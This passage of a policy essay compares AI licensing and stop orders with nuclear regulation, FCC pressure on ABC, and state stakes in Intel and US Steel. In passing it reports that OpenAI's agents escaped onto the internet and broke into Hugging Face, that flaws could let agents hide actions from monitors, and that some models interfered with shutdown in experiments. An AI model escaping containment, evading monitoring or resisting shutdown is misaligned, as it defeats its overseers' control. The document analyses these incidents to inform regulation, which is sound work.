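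A thief also needs chips to run the model, but a criminal group could afford to rent the 13 or so H100s needed to hold one copy. Large-scale use takes far more chips. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If 13 chips could serve 100 agents at once, a project of that size would need about 1,300. Cloud companies would probably notice a customer renting that many, and a regulator could order them to cut it off. A stop order can therefore limit how widely someone uses a stolen model, but it cannot prevent a small group from using it to write malicious software.

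The developer can do more before a theft than the regulator can after one. If the developer limits the outgoing connection from the computers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying the same file takes more than nine days, which gives its security staff time to notice. This works only if the limit applies to every route out. In July the agents got onto the internet through a server that OpenAI had connected for a different purpose.

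An order can bind a developer wherever its servers are, as the June letter to Anthropic did, so moving its computing to another country would not necessarily let it escape. A company with offices, staff and customers in the United States also has a lot to lose by disobeying. Large training runs are also hard to relocate. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and few places have that much power to spare. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

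These replies apply to companies that the state can punish. They don't help much against a foreign developer with its own data centres. A reactor regulator has no power over foreign plants either, but a foreign AI developer, unlike a foreign reactor operator, can offer its dangerous product to anyone with an internet connection.

### Hidden use, customers and competitors

Anyone can check whether a public chatbot is working, but outsiders cannot see how a developer uses a model internally. Logging reduces this problem. OpenAI's halt system has to track every research job to stop it, so it could produce the records that an inspector needs. The regulator could require the developer to keep these records for several years and forbid anyone to edit them.

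The records may be incomplete, though. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. An inspector would want a second source of evidence that the developer's software does not control, such as measurements of how heavily the chips are being used.

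Outside assessors could do some of this checking. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that such assessors would work in a secure environment on its premises, with a procedure for settling disputes. A regulator could give its own inspectors similar access and the power to choose what they examine.

One reason to keep shutdown orders narrow is that customers depend on the models. A grid operator keeps spare power stations ready in case a reactor stops, but a business that has built its product around one AI model may have no substitute. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, which helped some customers, and competitors sell similar services. OpenAI's pauses affected research and internal use, but the public could still use the company's already released models. If a fault affects only training, the regulator need not interrupt the public service.

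A more serious difficulty is that when one AI developer stops, its rivals can take its customers and perhaps its lead, whereas shutting down one reactor does not make the others more dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers at a staff meeting in September, although Siddiqui reports that agreement might be difficult. Altman had also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down, which helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. A government order to several companies would avoid much of that legal risk, because the companies would not be agreeing among themselves to limit competition.

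An order to one company may also leave the same danger at others. Axios reported that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down together because they shared a fault. An AI regulator that found a weakness common to several developers would need the power to do the same.

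### Harm before anyone notices

A reactor can deteriorate unnoticed for years, as Davis-Besse did, but its physical barriers usually give inspectors some time to act. AI agents can do damage within hours. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it had discovered much of that activity only by searching its records after July.

Better monitoring is the obvious remedy. OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not using them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitor using lessons from the same incident. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a new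 incident, within 15 minutes.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. A developer short of chips therefore has a reason to leave some jobs unmonitored, so a licence condition would have to specify which jobs must be monitored. Without such a condition, a regulator with the power to stop models might seldom know when to use it.

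In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop function should be where a model cannot reach it.

### What must exist before an order

Four preparations would make a stop order much more effective, and a regulator could require all of them as licence conditions.

The developer would keep an inventory of every stored version of a frontier model, including partly trained and modified ones, recording where each is stored and who can open it. OpenAI's discovery on 29 July shows why the inventory must exist before an emergency. Inspectors could test it by searching a sample of storage systems for unlisted versions.

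The failed shutdown of 20 September shows that companies required to have a stop function, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, should also be required to test it. Without warning, an inspector could choose a harmless job, order the company to stop it, and measure how long that takes, much as nuclear licensees must regularly test their diesel generators. The tests should cover each kind of shutdown order, because OpenAI's research system and its public services use different stop functions.

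Security of the weights has to come first, because a shutdown order cannot recover a stolen file. After July, OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. A developer could store its most dangerous models this way from the start, although its researchers would work more slowly.

**Agreed restart criteria.** An AI stop order should include restart terms, as the NRC's orders do. In September, OpenAI set its own conditions for ending its pause, which were to validate its repairs and further attack its own defences. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped that these would eventually become full safety cases,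 but accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

Some restart criteria are easy to write. If a model reached the internet through a gap in a filter, the developer can close the gap, add a second, independent barrier and let outsiders attack both. As with the recalculation of pipe supports in 1979, a test can show whether the repair works.

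Showing that a model will not look for another gap is much harder. The owner of Peach Bottom had a similar problem with its sleeping operators. OpenAI avoided the question in September by abandoning the run, but the same company will build the new model using similar methods. A regulator could demand evidence from tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and limit its access until it has built up a record. The regulator would also need to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Otherwise the developer will press for a date, as FirstEnergy did over Davis-Besse, and the regulator will have no standard for refusing.

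## How do licence powers fail through weakness, capture or political use?

A regulator with a clear standard for restarts still needs staff who can judge whether the developer has met it, and enough independence to refuse if it hasn't. Licensing can fail because the regulator is too weak to use its powers, because it has come to see safety as the industry does, or because a government uses the powers against companies it dislikes.

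### Too few people who know enough

A weak regulator may lack inspectors, technical knowledge or the will to impose costs on companies. An agency that cannot check a company's argument will find it hard to justify stopping the company's work. Expertise is not always enough. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had experts and had drafted a shutdown order, but it still let the reactor run for seven more weeks.

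The NRC has about $971 million and 2,802 full-time posts for the 2026 fiscal year, and has requested $892 million and 2,606 posts for 2027. Neither the American body that tests AI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can order a company to do anything. The American body gets about $10 million a year, roughly the NRC's budget per operating power reactor in the country, although that budget also covers fuel plants and medical isotopes. The British institute gets about eight times as much as the American body and says it has more than 100 technical staff.

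The American body, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders cannot tell which faults the government knows about.

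NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (NIST, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the work the government has already given it.

The British institute shows how much a small, skilled team can do. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. The institute can find faults in a model that a company hands over, but inspecting all of a developer's work throughout the year is a much bigger job.

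The usual safeguards against a weak regulator are a secure income and the freedom to pay competitive salaries. Fees could provide the income. If six large developers shared an annual bill of $84 million, each would pay $14 million, less than 0.5 per cent of what a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI each year.

Recruitment is harder. Staff at the British institute, other than senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. The NRC also struggles to keep people. GAO found that it had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, let the NRC hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had paid $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers.

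The NRC has also been slow to fix other weaknesses. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the agency had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO designated as priorities in May 2025.

### What the Fukushima inquiry found

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator depends on companies for information, recruits from them and hears from them far more often than from anyone else.

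Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In July 2012 a parliamentary inquiry chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and described the relationship between regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner, as "regulatory capture".

The inquiry found that by 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the agency did not make the company act. It also found that in the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure and had asked the electricity companies to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary.

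The agency also knew about the measures against large fires and explosions that the NRC had ordered at American plants in February 2002, but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. The regulator therefore had the relevant information on both tsunamis and power failures, and failed to act only because it was unwilling to impose the cost.

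In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. Parliament approves its five commissioners, who serve fixed terms and hold most of their meetings in public. The law also restricts transfers of staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The new regulator has been tougher. It kept TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shut over security failures, and in November 2024 it issued its first refusal under the post-accident rules, to the Tsuruga 2 reactor, because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath. But most of its original staff came from the old agency, and in February 2023 it voted four to one to approve a plan to let reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that outside deadlines were rushing the decision. Separating the regulator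 from the ministry evidently helped, though it did not remove the pressure.

AI regulators would depend heavily on the industry for recruits. The British institute's chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. Hogarth sold the stake after joining, at considerable personal cost. Selling shares removes a financial interest but does not change how someone thinks about risk. A rule against hiring from AI companies would leave the institute with few people who understand frontier models, so publishing its findings is probably a better protection against capture.

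### Would AI licensing protect incumbents?

Licensing rules can also help established companies by keeping rivals out. Suppose that the audits, security work and lawyers needed for an AI licence cost $15 million a year. That would be about 0.5% of the budget of a developer spending $3.3 billion a year on AI, but 30% for one spending $50 million. When Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect its lead.

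Thresholds and tiered duties answer much of this objection. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the $50 million company unless it trained a frontier model, and only the largest developers would have to hire a permanent evaluator. At that scale, the cost of chips excludes far more competitors than the cost of an audit.

A threshold can still discourage growth if crossing it imposes every duty at once. Spreading the duties over several tiers means a company takes on fewer at a time. Requiring approval before each release would be harder on newcomers, because a start-up may run out of money during a delay that a large company could survive. A fixed deadline for decisions could reduce this risk, but an understaffed regulator might then approve models it had not properly examined.

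Large developers may also prefer weak rules to rules that keep competitors out. Altman later turned against compulsory approval, and Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators work without a licence. Capture in AI could therefore mean lenient rules that suit the whole industry, including newcomers.

### The pressure on ABC

A government can use licence powers to punish a company for something unrelated to the licence's purpose, and a threat may be enough. The FCC licenses individual television stations, including those that ABC owns and the affiliates that carry its programmes. On 15 September 2025 the ABC talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel said that President Trump's supporters were trying to portray the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as "anything other than one of them".

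Two days later the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Carr suggested stations should refuse to carry the show and mentioned possible fines or the loss of licences. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many affiliates, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Sinclair, another large station owner, dropped it too. At the time, Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for its $6.2 billion purchase of a rival, Tegna.

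After protests from viewers, performers and some Republicans, ABC brought the show back on 23 September. Nexstar and Sinclair resumed it three days later. Carr denied having threatened any station's licence and said that the owners had responded to their local audiences. The timing strongly suggests that Carr's remarks had some effect, though the owners may also have had commercial reasons.

The FCC never issued an order against the show, so ABC had no order to appeal. ABC could have sued, because the Communications Act forbids the agency to censor broadcasts and the Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech they dislike. But it would have been suing the agency that renews its stations' licences, much as Anthropic would have had to sue the department it was negotiating with in June 2026. EchoStar also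 settled with Carr by selling spectrum. A company that depends on a regulator's goodwill has good reason to give in even when it would probably win in court.

### What independence rests on

A regulator's independence depends mainly on who can dismiss its leaders and who controls its rules and budget. The NRC's statute gives its five commissioners five-year terms and allows no more than three from one party. The President can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FCC's statute also sets terms and limits how many commissioners can come from one party, but it has never restricted removal. In December 2025, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not an independent agency, and the FCC deleted the word "independent" from a description on its website the same day.

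Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), increased White House involvement in the NRC's work. The NRC had to draft its new rules with the White House budget office and DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The order also required staff cuts and a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and reduced an expert committee on reactor safety to its legal minimum. It said the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety".

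The case for the order is serious. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the fossil fuels burned instead also harm people's health. But Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Japan separated the two jobs after Fukushima. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is adding to the pressure on nuclear regulators to lower their standards.

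On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. Hanson said the President had given no cause and had broken with the law and long-standing precedent. By August, after another commissioner resigned, the NRC had three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court later endorsed this kind of dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, it ruled six to three that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority held that these are executive powers, which belong to the President, and that anyone who exercises them must answer to him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials. The dissenting judges argued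 that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Like the FTC, the NRC makes rules, decides cases and punishes companies, so its members' statutory protection from removal is unlikely to survive a challenge. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could hardly claim to share.

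The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while calling for faster licensing, as Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*. In September Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, asked Nieh what would make the agency restore a safety requirement it had removed. In the same letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), they requested every formal objection NRC staff had filed against the changes. The answers would help show whether the agency still makes its own technical judgements.

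The US AI testing agency is even closer to the President. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Supporters told ABC News that the move could bring the agency more influence and money. Critics fear that the agency could soften its findings to please the industry.

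### Speed and protection against abuse

Procedures that protect a company from an unfair order also delay a justified one:

| Action | Time before it takes effect | When a court can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | About 90 minutes | The government withdrew it before any ruling |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | None | Generally after a final order, up to 45 days later |
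| Order under Anthropic's draft bill | Until a court agrees | Before it takes effect |
| Revocation of China Telecom's authorisations | 18 months after security agencies recommended it | The court ruled 14 months after the revocation |

Published standards make unequal treatment easier to spot, and they add the least delay in an emergency because the regulator writes them beforehand. For AI they will be incomplete, since models keep developing abilities that no standard covers. Written reasons take a little longer, but they commit the regulator to an explanation that others can check. If the evidence is secret, judges can read it privately, as they did in the China Telecom case.

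Hearings and court review catch more mistakes but can take months, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Fixed terms used to let commissioners make unpopular decisions without fearing for their jobs, but after *Slaughter*, they mostly just limit how long a commissioner can serve.

Congress can still make a commission harder for a President to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act. A President could also paralyse the commission by dismissing the minority members, which would suit a company that wanted no regulation.

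An AI law that let the government act first and go to court afterwards could make each order expire after a few days unless a judge had seen the evidence. A company could still lose several days' business to an abusive order.

These procedures do much less to correct a regulator that is too lenient. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American courts have generally declined to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The public therefore usually cannot make an agency issue an order, although a company can challenge one issued against it. Requiring the regulator to publish its inspection findings, with narrow exceptions for secrets, would at least let outsiders see which dangers it had decided to tolerate.

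## Would a licence give the state more authority over AI safety than shares or board seats?

A government without a licensing law could try to influence AI developers by owning part of them. Shares, board seats and golden shares carry rights under company law, but those rights rarely concern safety unless the parties write safety terms into a contract or the company's charter. The US government recently obtained shareholder rights in its deals with Intel and US Steel.

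### What each corporate right delivers

A minority shareholder votes on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, and receives a share of any profits the directors decide to pay out, but cannot give managers instructions. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires shareholders who ask for company records to show a proper purpose, and since 2025 they can usually get only formal documents such as board minutes.

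Even a very large investor may learn little about a company's decisions. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it heard that the board was dismissing Sam Altman only shortly before the announcement. Microsoft then helped bring Altman back by offering jobs to him and his staff, so its influence came largely from its money and computing power.

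A board seat brings more information, because a director reads the board's papers and can question managers. But directors owe their duties to the company, so they are normally not allowed to pass its secrets to the government.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects. A government's director could therefore argue for holding back a dangerous model without breaching any duty, but the other directors could outvote them. Shareholders with at least 2% of such a company can sue if its directors ignore this balance, but Delaware courts give informed and disinterested directors a lot of freedom. At OpenAI, a small holding of ordinary shares would not elect any directors, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints them under the terms of the company's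 October 2025 reorganisation.

The holder of a golden share can block the kinds of decisions the share covers but cannot initiate any. For example, a holder with a veto over closing a factory could keep it open but could not use the share to order repairs.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. According to Intel (2025), $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a defence programme.

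The government accepted "no Board representation or other governance or information rights" for its stake in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) adds that the government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It can vote freely only in a few cases, such as when a proposal would breach the deal or seriously harm its relationship with Intel.

The deal gives the government one way to influence Intel's strategy. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy roughly another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Selling the factories could therefore be expensive for Intel's other shareholders, but the government's right expires after five years.

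In exchange for its shares, which it votes as Intel's board recommends, the government gave up some of its existing influence. The agreement released Intel from many of the enforceable conditions attached to the grants. It also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion already paid or to share in the profits from it.

The stake has done very well as an investment. Intel's share price had roughly quadrupled by June 2026, according to Competition Policy International's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

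### The US Steel golden share

The US government obtained far more control over US Steel without buying any of its ordinary shares. In June 2025 President Trump let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) lists the main decisions that need the government's written consent:

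- reducing the investment Nippon Steel promised
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling its plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies

The companies have not published the full agreement. While Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates, and under any other president it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The golden share also lets the government appoint one director. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to a Commerce Department under secretary and the board seat to one of the department's lawyers. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global understood that the share carries no equity, so it should bring the government no profits.

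The vetoes work quickly. In September 2025 US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive and said that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it. The company reversed its decision within days (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*).

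Lutnick used the golden share to keep a plant running, but a safety regulator's most important power is to shut down an unsafe one. On 11 August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's Clairton coke works, near Pittsburgh, killed two workers. None of the golden share vetoes that Associated Press lists covers maintenance or working practices. Federal safety agencies, which have their own statutory powers, investigated the explosion.

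The golden share in US Steel also depended on government permission. Trump made the security agreement a condition of lifting a ban on the company's merger with Nippon Steel (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The companies accepted the vetoes because they could not complete the deal without them. An American AI developer that is not selling itself to a foreign buyer does not have that reason to agree.

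### The proposals for AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing federal stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public". Under the plan being discussed, companies would donate shares and the government might pay the returns to households as a dividend. Altman had been talking to the White House about the idea for more than a year.

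That week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the leading AI companies through compulsory share transfers. He wanted the money to support health care, education and housing.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

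Trump has since ruled out nationalising the AI developers. When *TIME* asked him why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a deal.

All of these versions, as reported, were plans for sharing money and included no safety powers. Deutscher noted that it was unclear whether officials would seek vetoes like those at US Steel. Sanders's 50% stake would let the state block most shareholder resolutions if the shares carried ordinary voting rights. But he put the approval and inspection powers that would give the state control over how companies develop AI in a separate bill.

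### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In a few cases in nuclear history, the state owned reactors but did not always regulate them. For example, the President appoints the board of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), but the NRC licenses the TVA's reactors.

TVA shut down all five of its operating reactors in 1985. The three at Browns Ferry in Alabama closed in March, after the NRC gave the plant its lowest rating in seven of ten categories (Lochbaum, *Fission Stories #44*, 2011). The two at Sequoyah in Tennessee closed in August, after a consulting firm found that TVA lacked the records to prove that all 1,800 safety systems there would work in an accident (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985). TVA estimated that replacing the electricity would cost $400,000 a day.

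The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) called both shutdowns voluntary, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said the plants could not operate without assurance that they were safe. On 17 September 1985 the NRC used its power to demand written answers from TVA under oath. NRC staff doubted that TVA could resolve safety questions alone, partly because workers were taking problems that TVA considered settled to the NRC, and some alleged reprisals for raising them. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* traced the trouble to the corporate level as well as to individual plants.

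The first Sequoyah reactor to restart had been shut for nearly three years, and the last at Browns Ferry for almost 22. Federal ownership had not prevented the decline, and it gave the government a large financial interest in restarting the reactors. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995) attributed TVA's $26 billion debt largely to nuclear delays, overruns and shutdowns, and warned that the federal government might have to pay some of it.

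TVA's later record is mixed. ENR reported that in 2011 Browns Ferry became only the fifth American plant to receive a red finding, over a valve that could have been faulty for many months. The NRC sent a team of 23 to review the plant. In late 2020 the NRC announced penalties of $903,471 over a 2015 start-up at TVA's Watts Bar plant, where operators had not followed procedures and TVA had given the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information (*NRC Fines TVA More Than $900,000 for Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*, 2020).

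TVA can also defend itself against the NRC. Both are federal bodies, but they are separate enough that TVA, which owns the reactors, can contest the NRC's charges before a licensing board. In 2020 the NRC fined TVA $606,942 for allegedly retaliating against two employees. A board rejected three of the four charges the next year, and the NRC withdrew the whole case, according to TVA's lawyers at Pillsbury (2021).

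### Rocky Flats

The federal government both owned the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, and regulated its nuclear safety. The plant made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Its owner, first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, hired contractors to run it. Congress had exempted such weapons plants from the licensing that applied to commercial reactors.

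Fires at the Rocky Flats plant in 1957 and 1969 burned plutonium inside the buildings, and the 1957 fire also released some outside. Leaking drums contaminated the soil. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year and never resumed. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offences and paid $18.5 million. The clean-up took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

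Federal prosecutors blamed a culture in the Department of Energy that put production ahead of environmental law. A National Academy of Sciences committee had already found in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at its weapons reactors. As a result, the department did not know enough about the reactors it owned.

Congress responded in 1988 by creating an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot order the Department of Energy to act. In 1992 Congress also let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste laws.

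### EDF

The French state has owned all of the electricity company EDF since 2023 and owned about 84% before that. A nuclear regulator that has been independent of ministers since 2006 can close EDF's reactors.

In September 2017 the regulator ordered EDF to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin in southern France because a severe earthquake might have collapsed part of a canal embankment and flooded the site. EDF strengthened the embankment and restarted the reactors that December. The year before, the regulator had made EDF bring forward inspections at five reactors because their steam generators might contain weak steel. Both orders reduced the income of a company that belonged mostly to the state.

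The French nuclear regulator has been less strict in other cases. In 2017 it let EDF use a reactor vessel at Flamanville whose steel fell short of the expected quality, on condition that EDF later replace the lid. Critics objected that refusal would have been extremely expensive because the vessel was already in place when tests revealed the flaw. No accident has melted fuel in EDF's present French reactors, although corrosion cracks forced EDF to shut down many of them in 2022.

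Although the French government owned 84% of EDF, that year it also used a decree rather than its shareholder votes to make the company sell more electricity below the market price. It wanted to hold down customers' bills. EDF challenged the decree in court.

EDF also runs Britain's nuclear power stations. Britain's regulator kept one of the Hunterston B reactors idle for more than two years without owning any part of it, and France's ownership of EDF did not change what the British licence required.

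### What these cases can show

TVA and EDF each had a state owner and an outside regulator that could keep reactors shut. Rocky Flats was also state-owned but had no outside nuclear regulator, and serious problems there lasted for decades. This suggests that state ownership is a poor substitute for separate inspection.

Three cases cannot prove that a licence gives the state more authority over safety than shares or board seats. Rocky Flats was a secret plant under pressure to produce weapons during the Cold War, so it might have been dangerous under any regulator. Private owners have also neglected safety, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

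Outside the nuclear industry, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared larger samples of publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. The study gives a reason to doubt that public ownership makes a company safer or easier to regulate, although an AI company in which the state held 5% would be very different from a city's water utility.

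### The instruments compared

| | Minority stake | Board seat | Golden share | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Public accounts and a few records | Board papers, usually confidential | What the company submits when it asks for consent | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand or inspect |
| Speed | Next shareholder vote | Next board meeting | Immediate for a listed decision | Immediate in an emergency, often months otherwise |
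| Technical detail | None | Depends on the director | Only what the list contains | High if the regulator has experts |
| Reach across all firms | One company per deal | One company per deal | One company per deal | Every company above the threshold |
| Change of owner | Survives unless the state sells or a buyer takes over the whole company | Depends on the right to appoint | Survives if the charter or agreement provides for it | Still binds the company, and a transfer may need consent |
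| Conflict of interest | The state profits when the company does | The director must serve the company | Little financial interest, but open to political use | None from ownership, though capture remains possible |

A licence lets the state set more detailed technical requirements, and apply them to more developers, than shares or board seats do. Those two advantages matter most for safety rules that have to cover competing developers. A licence also gives the state the best access to information, but only if the statute includes inspection, since a licensing law can omit any of the six powers.

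### The best case for ownership

A director can see plans before a regulator does. A developer's board may approve funding for a training run many months before the run starts, whereas a regulator that licenses releases would see only the finished model. The director could ask what the company expects the model to do and whether it has set aside enough computing power for monitoring.

Ownership can also give the state influence over decisions that are hard to write into a rule. A large shareholder can press for a different chief executive, more spending on security or a slower schedule. If the state is also paying for the company's data centres, it can make those changes a condition of the money.

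Governments can make such deals quickly. Intel and the Commerce Department signed theirs on 22 August 2025, and five days later Intel issued the first shares in return for money that Congress had already approved. The AI licensing bills have spent months in Congress without passing. If Congress has to approve donated AI shares, much of this speed advantage disappears, though a government could still negotiate vetoes in return for money it already has authority to spend.

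The strongest reason to use ownership is that nobody yet knows how to write complete safety standards for frontier AI. A regulator needs to point to a condition the company has breached or a danger the law describes, whereas a director can vote against a release because the safety evidence looks weak, and the holder of a golden share may not have to give reasons. A golden share in an AI developer could work much like a release licence for that one company, requiring the government's consent before the company publishes model weights, moves them abroad or releases a model that its own tests rate as dangerous.

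### How far that case goes

These benefits depend on what the company concedes, because it can give the state a share of its profits without giving it any control. The US government put $8.9 billion into Intel and received neither a board seat nor any right to information. OpenAI reportedly offered shares worth $42.6 billion, but there is no sign that it offered a veto over its models.

A director also learns about safety mainly from managers. At OpenAI, the managers who dealt with the crashed server in July 2026 had not heard about the agents' message board, so the directors probably would not have heard about it either. An inspector who can read the records and question engineers has a better chance of finding such a problem.

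Ownership would also have to extend to every dangerous developer. If the government held golden shares in five companies and a sixth refused, the sixth could release the kind of model the others had to hold back. A new company could avoid the vetoes by not taking the government's money. Sanders's compulsory transfers would solve this, but they would require a statute, and Congress could create a licence in the same statute.

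A state can license frontier AI without a complete rulebook, although the lack of standards makes licensing harder. An AI regulator could ask for a safety case, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, and withhold consent until it was persuaded. It would then have to give reasons that a court could examine, and it could build standards from its decisions, whereas boardroom votes usually remain secret.

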